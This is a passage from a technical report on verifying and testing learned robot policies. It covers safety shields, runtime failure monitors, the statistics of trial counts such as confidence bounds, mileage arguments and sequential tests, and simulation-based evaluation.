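Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, propose an architecture called FEARL that addresses both problems. It splits the policy into a large controller and a small safety module. The controller reduces the camera image and the instruction to a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. The safety module receives this list and readings from simple sensors, and it alone chooses the action. In one version, the controller is SmolVLA, with about 256 million parameters.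 The safety module has two layers of 32 neurons, or roughly 2,000 parameters, which is small enough to analyse.

The rules refer only to the simple sensors. For indoor navigation with a wheeled robot, the sensor is a LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. The software reduces its scan to 11 distances spread over the 180 degrees in front of the robot. The robot can turn left, turn right or go forward. One of the five rules is:

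rays 5, 6 and 7 all at most 0.2 m → not forward

The safety module must obey this rule for every list of numbers the controller could send, so the analysis requires no knowledge of the controller. If SmolVLA mistakes a wall for a doorway, its output is still a list of numbers between −1 and 1, which the proof covers.

Before the robot goes into use, a program called ε-ProVe divides the safety module's possible inputs into certified regions, where it has found that the module obeys all the rules, and uncertified ones. When the robot is running, actions in a certified region pass unchanged, while in an uncertified region the shield checks each action and replaces it if it breaks a rule. Corsi and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: a simple game in a square arena, indoor navigation, and outdoor navigation with a four-legged robot. They tried two controllers on the indoor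 task.

| Task | Inputs certified | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Steps changed by shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena game | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

The analysis took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes. With the shield, no violations occurred in any of the four cases.

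The shield lowered the success rate only slightly except with SmolVLA, where the rate fell by 11.9 percentage points while the shield removed violations in 2.7% of runs. The robot lost more than four successes for each violation prevented. One possible reason is that a blocked robot turned away, headed for the same obstacle again and ran out of time, but this can't be confirmed from the published results. The SmolVLA version had a larger certified share than the other indoor version and the outdoor one, yet the shield intervened in it most. The certified share measures how many inputs are safe, not how often the robot encounters them, so it is a poor predictor of how much a shield will disturb a robot.

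Corsi and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the shield can reduce the reward, but it is too loose to be useful here. The limit is at least the product of the number of steps, the uncertified share and the largest possible reward. For SmolVLA that is at least 500 × 0.088 = 44 times the largest possible reward, so the theorem would hold even if the shield ruined every run.

### How strong the certificate is

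"Certified" means something weaker here than in the proofs for small controllers. ε-ProVe samples points from a box of inputs. If the samples indicate that the whole box is safe, it accepts the box. Otherwise it splits the box into smaller ones and tests those. With 3,500 points per box, as in the simulated tasks, a box that is 0.5% unsafe would pass by luck only about twice in 100 million attempts, but a much smaller unsafe region can easily go unnoticed. The method therefore guarantees, with 99.99% confidence, that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe.

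To turn this into a statement about behaviour, one has to know where the robot spends its time. Corsi and colleagues prove that

share of steps with a violation ≤ ρ · M · D

where ρ is the permitted unsafe fraction, M the certified share, and D measures how strongly the robot concentrates on its most frequent inputs. If it visited all inputs equally often, D would be 1. For the custom indoor controller the bound would then be 0.005 × 0.789, or about 0.4% of steps, which is two steps in a run of 500.

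Real robots encounter some inputs more often than others. Suppose the room is cramped, so all 11 distances stay in the lower half of their range. The robot then encounters at most 1 in 2,048 (2¹¹) of the possible readings, so D is at least 2,048. This makes the bound more than 800%, which rules nothing out. The theorem therefore does not explain the absence of violations in simulation, though that absence is still good evidence about the tested conditions.

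A shield that checked every step would not need the certificate. With three actions and five rules, each check would take only a few comparisons. Corsi and colleagues are concerned with harder cases, in which a robot chooses from a continuous range of actions under many constraints and the search for a safe replacement can be too slow for the control loop. In those cases, skipping the check in certified regions saves time but leaves a small risk that those regions contain an unsafe spot.

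The rules also leave gaps. Neighbouring rays are 18 degrees apart, or about 6 cm at a distance of 20 cm, so a chair leg 3 cm wide can block at most one ray. Each rule requires at least two short readings, so none forbids the robot from driving into the leg. On the physical robot, the software replaces missing readings with the maximum of 3 m, so a glass door that returns no light looks like open floor. The software also averages the last three to five scans to suppress noise. At 0.25 m/s, averaging five scans makes a wall appear about 5 cm further away than it is, which is a quarter of the 20 cm safety distance. A proof about the safety module cannot reveal these problems, because they arise before the readings reach it.

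The physical test used a wheeled Stretch robot in an area of about 2.5 by 1.8 m. Its controller processed only language, so this was not a test of a VLA model. For this controller, the analysis certified 77.1% of the inputs with 97.6% confidence. The robot never collided in 18 episodes with the shield, but collided in 27.8% of episodes without it, which corresponds to 5 of 18. It reached its goal in 61.1% of episodes both with and without the shield. If the shield had made no difference, all five collisions would have happened in the unshielded episodes only about 2% of the time, so the shield very probably helped. But 18 episodes without a collision are too few to rule out a true collision rate of about 15% with the shield.

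One episode shows the advantage of separate sensors. When the device that tracked the robot's position gave a wrong location, the robot lost its way but still avoided the obstacles because the LiDAR was unaffected.

### Dangers that require understanding

A LiDAR reading does not show whether an object is a person or a cupboard. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their rules exclude dangers a robot can recognise only from images, such as a glass near the edge of a table. This is a serious omission for the cup arm, because much of what could go wrong depends on what an object is, what it contains and who is about to reach for it.

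A filter can also use cameras, but it is then subject to their errors. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, put such a filter on π0.5. The software encloses the gripper and each nearby object in its own ellipsoid. A barrier function, like the braking formula for the gripper at the table edge, keeps the gripper's ellipsoid from touching the others. The filter changes each action as little as possible, and if no safe action exists, the arm makes an emergency stop.

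The gripper has to touch the object it is meant to pick up, so the filter must identify that object. Earlier filters used a separate vision model for this, which was too slow to use more than once per run. Park and colleagues found a small part of π0.5's own network whose activity concentrates on the object the arm is heading for. Reading this activity takes 0.8 milliseconds, and the whole filter takes 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 available at each step.

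In simulated tasks with added obstacles, the arm collided in 48.5% to 95% of episodes without the filter and in 6.5% to 45.5% with it. When the obstacles moved, tracking them throughout the run kept collisions to between 14% and 34% of episodes, compared with 50% to 90.5% for a simpler filter that located them only at the start. With the new filter, the task success rate rose from 43% to 71% in one group of tasks, perhaps because collisions had been spoiling the runs, but fell from 47% to 35% in another.

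These collision rates are much too high for work near people, even though the filter is based on a sound mathematical condition. The condition covers the gripper but not the rest of the arm. It also takes the ellipsoids' positions and the choice of target from learned components that can be wrong. If one of these components mistakenly identifies a wine glass as the target, the filter stops treating the glass as an obstacle.

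### Monitors that predict failure

A runtime monitor estimates from patterns in data whether the robot is about to fail. Because it doesn't need a rule that separates safe actions from unsafe ones, as a shield does, it can respond to a much wider range of problems, but its predictions can be wrong.

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-VLA*, trained a monitor that checks each chunk of actions before the robot carries it out. The training examples came from reinforcement learning, in which a second network estimates how promising each situation is. A chunk counted as invalid if it made the situation much worse, or if a failure such as a dropped object followed soon afterwards. When the monitor rejects a chunk, the policy draws another, up to a fixed number of attempts. The average success rate on a set of simulated manipulation tasks rose from 30.79% to 37.62%.

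The monitor let through 2% of invalid chunks in a separate test. If a policy proposes ten invalid chunks during a task and the monitor's errors are independent, at least one gets through in about 18% of tasks. Each check takes 183.9 milliseconds on average, during which a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 18 cm. Such a monitor can make a weak policy more successful, but it cannot replace separation monitoring.

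Another approach is to check the policy itself for signs that it is becoming unreliable. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that combines two detectors. The first uses the overlap between chunks. If a policy plans 16 actions but carries out only 8 before planning again, the old and new plans both cover the next 8. When the policy is working well, the two plans should be similar for those actions. If the first plan passes the teapot on the left and the second passes it on the right, the arm may hit it. Because each plan is drawn at random, a single change of direction could be due to chance, so the detector compares the distributions of possible plans and raises an alarm when they differ too much.

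Some failing policies behave consistently, such as one that leaves the arm motionless. Sentinel's second detector therefore gives video of the run to a vision-language model, which answers questions about whether the robot is making progress. This is slower, but a stalled arm rarely needs an immediate response. Together, the two detectors caught more than 97% of failures of diffusion policies in simulated and physical tests. Agia counts a failure as detected if the alarm comes at any point in the failed run, so the figure does not show how many alarms came early enough to prevent harm.

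Every such monitor needs an alarm threshold, and conformal prediction, a statistical method, can set one with a guaranteed limit on the rate of false alarms. Suppose a laboratory records 50 successful rollouts, notes the highest alarm score in each, and sets the threshold at the second-highest of these 50 numbers. If the next successful rollout is run under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it exceeds the threshold and sets off a false alarm is therefore at most 2/51, or about 3.9%. The argument works for any policy, however large its network, and for any kind of score.

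This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, and a score unrelated to failure would satisfy it equally well. To limit missed failures in the same way, the laboratory would need 50 recorded failures, and the guarantee would cover only failures similar to those. Sentinel, like many such monitors, requires only successful rollouts for calibration, because failures are expensive to collect and hard to anticipate.

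The 3.9% also depends on the next rollout resembling the recorded ones, but a monitor is most needed when something has changed, for example when the kitchen has new lighting or a child is at the table. The 51 scores then no longer come from the same conditions, so the 3.9% no longer applies. The monitor may still give a useful warning, since unfamiliar situations often raise the score, but nobody can say in advance how often it will.

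### Safe steps into a dead end

Even a perfect check of the next action can let the robot move into a position where every action is forbidden. Under FEARL's indoor rules, for example, the robot may not turn left or go forward when there are obstacles within 20 cm on the left. When there are obstacles within 20 cm on the right, it may not turn right or go forward. The robot may take only permitted steps into a narrow gap between two cupboards, where both rules apply and together forbid all three of its actions.

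The barrier function for the gripper at the table edge avoids this problem because it includes the braking distance, so a safe next action always exists. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability extends this idea to other systems, but it is impractical for a VLA model in a furnished room because there are no equations to work from and far too many variables.

Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, ask how likely a robot is to finish its task safely if it takes a given action and the same frozen policy then continues. An action is a dead end for that policy if the probability is zero, even if another policy could still finish the task safely. Calculating the probability exactly would mean following every possible future, so their method, VICS-G, uses a rough substitute. VICS-G normally leaves the policy's choice unchanged, but it compares up to a dozen or so alternatives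 when, for example, the policy proposes an action that has just failed or led to a collision. It scores them by how likely the policy is to choose them, how safe the next movement looks, and how likely they seem, based on recent attempts, to lead to further progress.

They tested VICS-G on simulated household tasks such as finding an apple and fetching an object, in six combinations of task and policy. It lowered the average safety cost, which counts events such as collisions, by 1.9% to 57.5%, and the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unmodified policy's. A comparison method that considered only the policy's preference and the safety of the next movement lowered the safety cost more in every case, by 36% to 88.3%, but its success rate was 3.5 to 20.3 points below the unmodified policy's. Its runs were also shorter, and some of its apparent safety came from ending the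 task early. In one search for an apple, the policy alone failed (safety cost 23), the comparison method stopped before reaching the apple (3), and VICS-G reached it (11).

VICS-G does not guarantee safety, and it never examines a dead end that its first check misses. Nguyen and colleagues also tried simulating ahead at one early point in a run. They simulated four continuations for each of up to three actions and chose the action with the best results. The share of tasks completed without any safety cost rose from 27.91% to 30.23%, or 4 more tasks out of 172. A kitchen robot would need an accurate simulation of its kitchen to do the same.

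Engineers conventionally make sure that a robot always has a safe next action by letting it stop at any time. This works for an arm bolted to a table, unless stopping would leave it in a dangerous position, such as holding hot coffee over someone's lap. A humanoid carrying a box up a staircase can't safely stop at any moment, so its makers have to ensure, before each step, that it can still reach a position where it can safely come to rest.

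## How many trials does it take to trust a robot?

When a policy is too large to verify, its makers have to run it repeatedly and count the failures. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the cup arm delivers nine cups out of ten, the estimate is 90%, but a policy with a true rate of 60% would do at least this well in about one such test in 22, and a policy with a true rate of 99% would drop at least one cup in about one test in ten.

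### Nine successes in ten

Clopper and Pearson published the standard method of calculating a confidence interval from yes-or-no results in 1934. The interval's lower limit is the success rate at which nine or more successes in ten would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which nine or fewer would. The two limits solve

10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025 and 1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025

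so the interval runs from about 55% to 99.7%. If a laboratory calculates such intervals for many tests, at least 95% of them will contain the true rate.

NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* (July 2026) gives the intervals for larger tests with the same 90% success rate. The interval runs from 80.5% to 95.9% after 70 rollouts and from 88.0% to 91.8% after 1,030. Reducing the largest error from about 10 percentage points to about 2 takes roughly 15 times as many rollouts. In general, halving the interval's width takes about four times as many.

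Few laboratories run that many trials on a physical robot, because somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt. Snyder and colleagues note that studies of robot manipulation often have only 10 to 60 trials, and that many do not report whether their comparisons are statistically valid.

### When nothing goes wrong

A perfect record has its own simple formula. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of no failures in n independent rollouts is (1 − f)ⁿ. When this probability is below 5%, the rate f is hard to reconcile with the result. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

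f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If each rollout takes a minute, including the time to reset the table, and the arm works day and night, the cost is:

| Rollouts without a failure | Failure rate is below | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 10 minutes |
| 30 | 9.5% | 30 minutes |
| 60 | 4.9% | 1 hour |
| 300 | 1% | 5 hours |
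| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 weeks |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 5.7 years |

Dong and colleagues trained a robot arm to flip an egg. It succeeded in all 30 trials, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

These numbers are minimums, because they assume no failures. With one failure, showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 rollouts instead of 30,000. If the laboratory retrains the policy to fix the failure, it strictly has to restart the count, because the retrained policy is a new one.

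A robot also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If the arm's true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half of what the specification allows, it will get through 30,000 rollouts without a failure only about 22% of the time. A laboratory that tests twenty policies, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, should expect one of them to pass by luck, and the 95% confidence level is misleading if the laboratory reports only that policy.

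### The mileage argument

In 2016 the same reasoning led to a discouraging conclusion about self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, treated each mile as a trial. In 2013 there had been 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles of driving in the United States. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to compare themselves with these rates, at 95% confidence:

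| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the safety of such cars before their release, at least for deaths and injuries.

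Ten years later, driverless fleets have produced good evidence on injuries. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, it reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. That 95% reduction means about 3 such crashes instead of about 58. The numbers are Waymo's own, although it publishes the underlying data. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) summarises an independent study that found 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

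This was possible because the improvement was so large. The 161 million miles in the table apply to a car that is only 20% better than human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 50% reduction in injuries would take about 16 million miles, and Waymo's reduction is even larger.

Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category because even this fleet has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would cover that distance without a death about 5% of the time, so even a record of no deaths would barely count as evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers.

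The comparison is also limited for injuries. It covers surface streets but not motorways, in cities that get little snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped beforehand.

More importantly, the fleet collected this evidence while carrying passengers, so it wasn't available in advance to show that the first rides would be safe. Waymo uses other methods to decide whether a new version of its software is ready. The published crash rates combine many versions, so a bad one could go unnoticed for some time. Quartz put the total at over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million in the following three months. At the average rate so far, that distance would produce about 0.6 crashes with a serious injury or a death. A version twice as dangerous would produce about 1.1, a difference too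 small to distinguish from chance.

### The whole range of results

Counting successes discards most of what happens in a rollout. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, bound the entire distribution of a score instead. For the cup arm, the score might be the smallest distance between the cup and any person during the run. For every distance x, let Fₙ(x) be the share of n test rollouts in which the cup came that close or closer, and F(x) the true share over all possible rollouts. With 95% confidence,

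F(x) ≤ Fₙ(x) + √(3/(2n))

for every x at once. After 50 rollouts the added margin is 17.3 percentage points. If the cup came within 10 cm of somebody in one of the 50, it will do so in at most 19.3% of all rollouts. Vincent and colleagues use an exact calculation that gives a slightly smaller margin.

Because the bound covers all distances together, engineers can look at the results before choosing which distance to worry about. This helps them notice a policy that has a good average but a long tail of bad runs. However, the bound's guarantee about the tail is weaker. If the cup never came within 5 cm of anyone in 50 rollouts, the bound still allows for up to 17.3% of runs to come that close. The failure-free formula allows for only 5.8%, provided that the engineers chose the 5 cm limit before the test. Reducing the bound's margin to one percentage point would take about 15,000 rollouts.

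Vincent and colleagues checked their bounds on five simulated tasks. For each task they calculated 100 bounds, each from 40 rollouts, and compared them with the results of 1,000 further rollouts. The bounds held in 91% to 97% of cases, close to the intended 95%. When they used the 40 rollouts as an estimate with no margin, the estimate was too optimistic about half the time.

### Stopping early

Much testing compares two policies, for example before and after a change to the training data. If one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 90%, a conventional test needs about 200 rollouts of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the policies turn out to be very different, most of those rollouts are unnecessary.

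Checking the results during the trials and stopping as soon as the difference looks significant makes false alarms more common, because random variation could produce a significant-looking difference at any check. With five evenly spaced checks, a nominal 5% risk of declaring a difference between two equally good policies rises to about 14%. Adding more trials when the first batch is inconclusive causes the same problem.

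Sequential tests account for repeated checks from the start. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes STEP, a sequential test for yes-or-no results that needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier methods. STEP can't use partial credit, so an arm that drops the cup just short of the tray counts the same as one that never moves.

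N-SCORE, the method that Snyder and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Success*, accepts any score between 0 and 1. The laboratory starts with a number X = 1. In each round it runs the old policy and the new one once, scores both rollouts, and updates

X ← X · (1 + ξ · (new score − old score))

The software chooses the factor ξ, between 0 and 1, before each round, using only the results of earlier rounds. If X reaches 1/α, the laboratory stops and concludes that the new policy is better on average. Here α is the accepted risk of reaching this conclusion wrongly, so for a 5% risk X has to reach 20. If X has not reached 20 after a maximum number of rounds, the comparison remains undecided. With ξ fixed at 0.5 for simplicity, a test might begin like this:

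| Round | Old score | New score | X is multiplied by | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.83 |

X changes like the wealth of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets part of it on the new policy in every round. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler's average wealth can't exceed £1. If many such gamblers each stop on reaching £20, at most one in twenty can get there, because otherwise their money alone would bring the average above £1. This result, known as Ville's inequality, means that if the new policy is no better, the probability that X ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the laboratory looks at the results.

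The choice of ξ affects only the speed of the test. A large ξ makes X grow quickly when the new policy keeps winning, but it also makes X shrink faster when wins and losses alternate. With ξ = 0.5, a win by 0.6 followed by a loss by 0.6 multiplies X by 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, even though the two policies are level over the two rounds. N-SCORE sorts the earlier scores into bins, uses them to estimate how often each pair of scores occurs, and picks the ξ that would make X grow fastest. It updates X with the exact scores, so coarse bins can slow the test but cannot make it invalid.

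Snyder and colleagues applied the method to existing records of more than 4,500 hardware rollouts and 2,000 simulated ones. Some of the data came from a Toyota Research Institute study that compared policies with and without prior training on a broad range of tasks. On five hardware tasks, N-SCORE with partial credit used 286 of the 500 available rollouts, or 43% fewer, and reached a decision on four tasks. STEP, using yes-or-no results from the same rollouts, used 376 and reached a decision on only two. On five simulated tasks, N-SCORE used 598 of 2,000 rollouts, which is the basis for the paper's headline saving of "up to 70%".

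More of this saving probably comes from partial credit than from the details of N-SCORE. WSR, an older general-purpose method, needed only 260 trials on the same hardware tasks when it also used partial credit. Five tasks are too few to rank the two methods, but on a large set of artificial data N-SCORE needed about 16% fewer trials than WSR.

The other hardware data came from RoboArena, a project that collects real-world tests from many evaluators. To rank four policies, a laboratory must make six comparisons, and dividing the 5% risk among them raises the threshold for X from 20 to 120. N-SCORE ranked all four after about 1,420 of roughly 2,560 rollouts. It separated the weakest policy from the others after 18 rollouts, while two of the more closely matched policies needed 503 each. A sequential test saves the most rollouts when policies differ widely, and it still needs many to detect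 a small difference.

The better of two policies may still be too poor to use, so Vincent and colleagues recommend bounding each policy's success rate separately. Partial credit can even reverse the ranking by success rate. Suppose one policy always carries the cup nine tenths of the way and then drops it, while another delivers 80% of cups and doesn't move the rest of the time. Their average scores are 0.9 and 0.8, so given enough trials, N-SCORE would rate the policy that never delivers a cup as the better one.

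### Trials that are less informative than they look

All these calculations assume that the rollouts are independent, meaning that their results neither affect one another nor share a hidden cause. Suppose that a laboratory tests the cup arm 100 times in each of ten kitchens and sees no failures. For 1,000 independent rollouts, the formula puts the failure rate below 0.3%. But if the arm either always works or always fails in a given kitchen, for example because of the colour of the counter, the 99 rollouts after the first in each kitchen add no information. The laboratory has in effect run ten trials, and the arm could fail in up to 25.9% of kitchens.

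RoboArena's evaluators run every policy in the same scene before they set up the next one. Snyder and colleagues warn that this can make a test overconfident, because a scene that suits one policy may be especially hard for another. Their strictest correction, which they did not apply, would keep the result of one randomly chosen policy per scene and discard the rest, leaving about 160 of the 641 rollouts per policy. The problem affects the gambling argument less than they suggest, because the argument requires only that each new bet be fair on average, and two policies can share a scene without making the bet unfair. Reusing the same few scenes would be a more serious problem.

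A laboratory that keeps running rollouts until the success rate looks good, then calculates an ordinary confidence interval, will overestimate the robot's success rate. Vincent and colleagues recommend writing down the number of rollouts and the rule for choosing starting positions before the first rollout, unless the test is sequential.

Conditions must also stay the same during and after the test. Vincent and colleagues note that light can change between rollouts, for example as the sun sets. With Google's foam dice, success rates drifted over months even though the policy did not change. A new setting can have a much larger effect. Vincent and colleagues tested a policy that had been trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. When they added other objects, none of them red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 rollouts. With another red object in view, it succeeded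 in 4 of 50, often failing to grasp the cup. At 95% confidence, the true success rate was at least 64.1% in the first setting and at least 3.5% in the second. A user who requires 60% could accept the robot for the first setting only.

The researchers had expected the red object to cause trouble, but such effects are often hard to predict. In simulation, painting a can lime green and the floor beige made one policy perform much worse, while turning a cube blue hardly affected another.

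A robot that passes a long test can still fail much more often in use if conditions occasionally change. Suppose the cup arm fails once in 10,000 rollouts under laboratory lighting. If one run in 100 at home takes place in strong glare, and the arm fails in a tenth of those, its overall failure rate at home is about 11 in 10,000. Even 30,000 laboratory rollouts without a failure would not show how often the arm fails in glare.

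Finally, evaluators have to agree on what counts as a success. NVIDIA describes a simulated robot that was told to put all plastic bottles in a bin. It did so, but it also put in an orange. The robot had done what the instruction literally said, though some people might not call that a success. NVIDIA's software therefore also logs dropped objects, collisions and grasps of the wrong object, and measures how smoothly the arm moves. A laboratory that chooses among such measures only after seeing the results can usually find one that favours its own policy.

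### Rare and severe failures

Suppose two robot arms each deliver 95% of cups. When the first fails, it leaves the cup on the counter. The second usually does the same, but once in 1,000 runs it tips hot coffee over somebody. The success rate doesn't show this difference, and a test with 50 rollouts has only about a 5% chance of including a scalding. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the laboratory would need about 3,000 rollouts, with a dummy in place of the person.

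Near misses can give an earlier warning because they happen more often than accidents. If a robot carrying a cup repeatedly tilts it almost far enough to spill, engineers can act before a spill happens. But to estimate an accident rate from near misses, they have to assume how the two are related, and they cannot check that assumption until they have recorded some accidents.

Giving severe failures more weight in the score does not avoid the problem. Suppose a scalding counts as 1,000 times as bad as an undelivered cup. On N-SCORE's scale from 0 to 1, a scalding then scores 0, an undelivered cup 0.999 and a delivery 1. Even if the new policy delivers every cup and the old one delivers none, each round multiplies X by at most 1.001, so X takes about 3,000 rounds to reach 20. This slowness is justified because, with these weights, a new policy that scalds somebody more than once in 1,000 runs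 would be worse than an arm that never delivers anything. By the failure-free formula, ruling that out takes about 3,000 rollouts without an accident.

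## Can simulation and the search for failures stand in for real trials?

A simulated robot can carry out thousands of rollouts without anyone resetting a table or risking a burn. Suppose a computer cluster runs 1,000 copies of the cup arm at once, and each rollout takes half a minute. The cluster completes 30,000 rollouts in 15 minutes, compared with three weeks for the physical arm, and 3 million in about 25 hours, compared with 5.7 years.

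Simulation also makes it easy to vary the conditions. RoboLab, NVIDIA's platform for testing robot policies, can change many features of a scene at once and then estimate which are associated with failure. For example, if the camera sits low in 20% of all runs but in 70% of the failed ones, its height probably matters. On RoboLab's tasks, vague instructions consistently led to failures, and no policy completed more than four complex subtasks in a row.

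### The sim-to-real gap

All these results apply to a simulated robot, and a policy may behave differently on the physical one. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) attribute this sim-to-real gap to visual mismatches, such as differences in lighting and textures, and to inaccurate physics, such as the wrong friction when objects touch.

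Running more simulations does not reduce the gap between the simulated and real success rates. If the cup arm succeeds 95% of the time in simulation and 80% in reality, 3 million simulated runs will estimate the simulated rate to within about 0.03 percentage points, but that rate will still be 15 points higher than the real one.

NVIDIA warns that many benchmarks also use the same simulated images for training and testing, so a high score may only show that the policy has memorised the set-up. Engineers can instead reconstruct a real scene from photographs, but this can take more than an hour per scene. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) adds that these reconstructions still look different from reality. It therefore keeps to physical trials, with a limit of 100, and software uses the results so far to pick the next combination of camera position,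 table height and object position.

### Testing inside a video model

In a conventional simulator, someone has to build a digital model of every object and set its physical properties. A learned world model instead uses a network to predict what the robot's cameras will show. The policy receives an image and outputs actions, the world model generates the images that should follow, and the policy uses those to produce its next actions.

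Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, built such a system at Google DeepMind. They further trained Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, on robot recordings so that it could predict the views of four cameras from the current images and the robot's planned movements. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on a two-armed robot, across five tasks that included putting grapes into a compartment of a box.

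In familiar scenes, the video model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones. The team then changed the scenes with an image editor and recreated the results physically. For the policy that had done best in familiar scenes, the model correctly predicted that extra soft toys on the table would do the least harm, a coloured cloth in the background more, and an unfamiliar object to handle the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but it is based on only four kinds of change, and chance alone would produce a correlation that high about 7% of the time.

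The model also ranked some conditions in the wrong order. Choromanski and colleagues compared each condition with those the model had wrongly placed above or below it, and recorded the largest difference in real success rates. These differences averaged 0.06, or 6 percentage points. With four conditions, a single swapped pair would give this average if its real success rates were 12 points apart. Policies were hardest to compare on unfamiliar objects, because every policy did badly with them.

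The predicted success rates were also lower than the real ones, so the model was better at comparing policies than at estimating how often each would succeed. An object sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching another. Each run lasted only eight seconds, and people had to watch the videos and score them.

Other world models have similar problems. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that Ctrl-World, one such model, agreed with real trials on whether policies follow instructions but underestimated how well they carry them out. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that earlier video models accumulated errors in long runs, including a gradual drift in the robot's position. The policy then reacts to a situation that its actions would not have produced.

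### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

Badithela and colleagues combine the two kinds of trial in a method called SureSim. They run the policy in many simulated scenes, pick some of those scenes at random, and repeat them on the physical robot. The estimate is

real success rate ≈ simulated mean + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired trials

Suppose the cup arm succeeds in 90% of 2,000 simulated runs, and the laboratory repeats 50 of them on the real arm. Both runs succeed in 38 pairs, and both fail in 5. Only the simulated run succeeds in 6 pairs, and only the real run succeeds in one. The average difference between real and simulated success is (1 − 6)/50, or −10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 80%.

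The 50 real trials alone would have given an estimate of 78%, with a typical error of 5.9 points. The corrected estimate has a typical error of 5.1 points. Matching that without simulation would take about 65 real trials, so simulation has reduced the number needed by 23%. This example is invented, but Badithela and colleagues found reductions of 20–25% for a diffusion policy and for π0, the predecessor of π0.5.

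The saving is modest because it depends on how often each simulated run matches its real counterpart. If the real and simulated results had differed in 16 of the 50 pairs, the corrected estimate would have been less precise than the real trials alone. A simulator can rank eight policies correctly and still be poor at predicting whether a particular cup will fall. Badithela and colleagues include one case in which the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help. Even then, their confidence intervals become wider but remain valid, as long as the scenes are a random sample of the conditions of use.

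In much existing data, the simulated runs have no matching real runs, for example because they used different scenes. *X4Val* (2026) trains a network on such data to predict real results, then uses the predictions to reduce the error of the real-world estimate. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) use simulated data to place bets on the real results, and prove that, under certain conditions, this gives a better estimate than averaging the real trials.

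None of these methods removes the need for real trials when failures are rare. Even if all 50 pairs agree, the real and simulated arms could, by the failure-free formula, still differ in up to 5.8% of runs, so 50 pairs are far too few to confirm a simulated failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Looking for a bad run

Most randomly chosen runs are uneventful. Falsification searches for the exceptions. Manganaris and colleagues define it as an attempt to find an input that makes a system violate its specification. For a robot, the input is usually a starting state x₀ and a series of disturbances w, and the search tries to

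minimise ρ(x₀, w)

where ρ is the run's margin under the specification. If it is negative, the search has found a counterexample.

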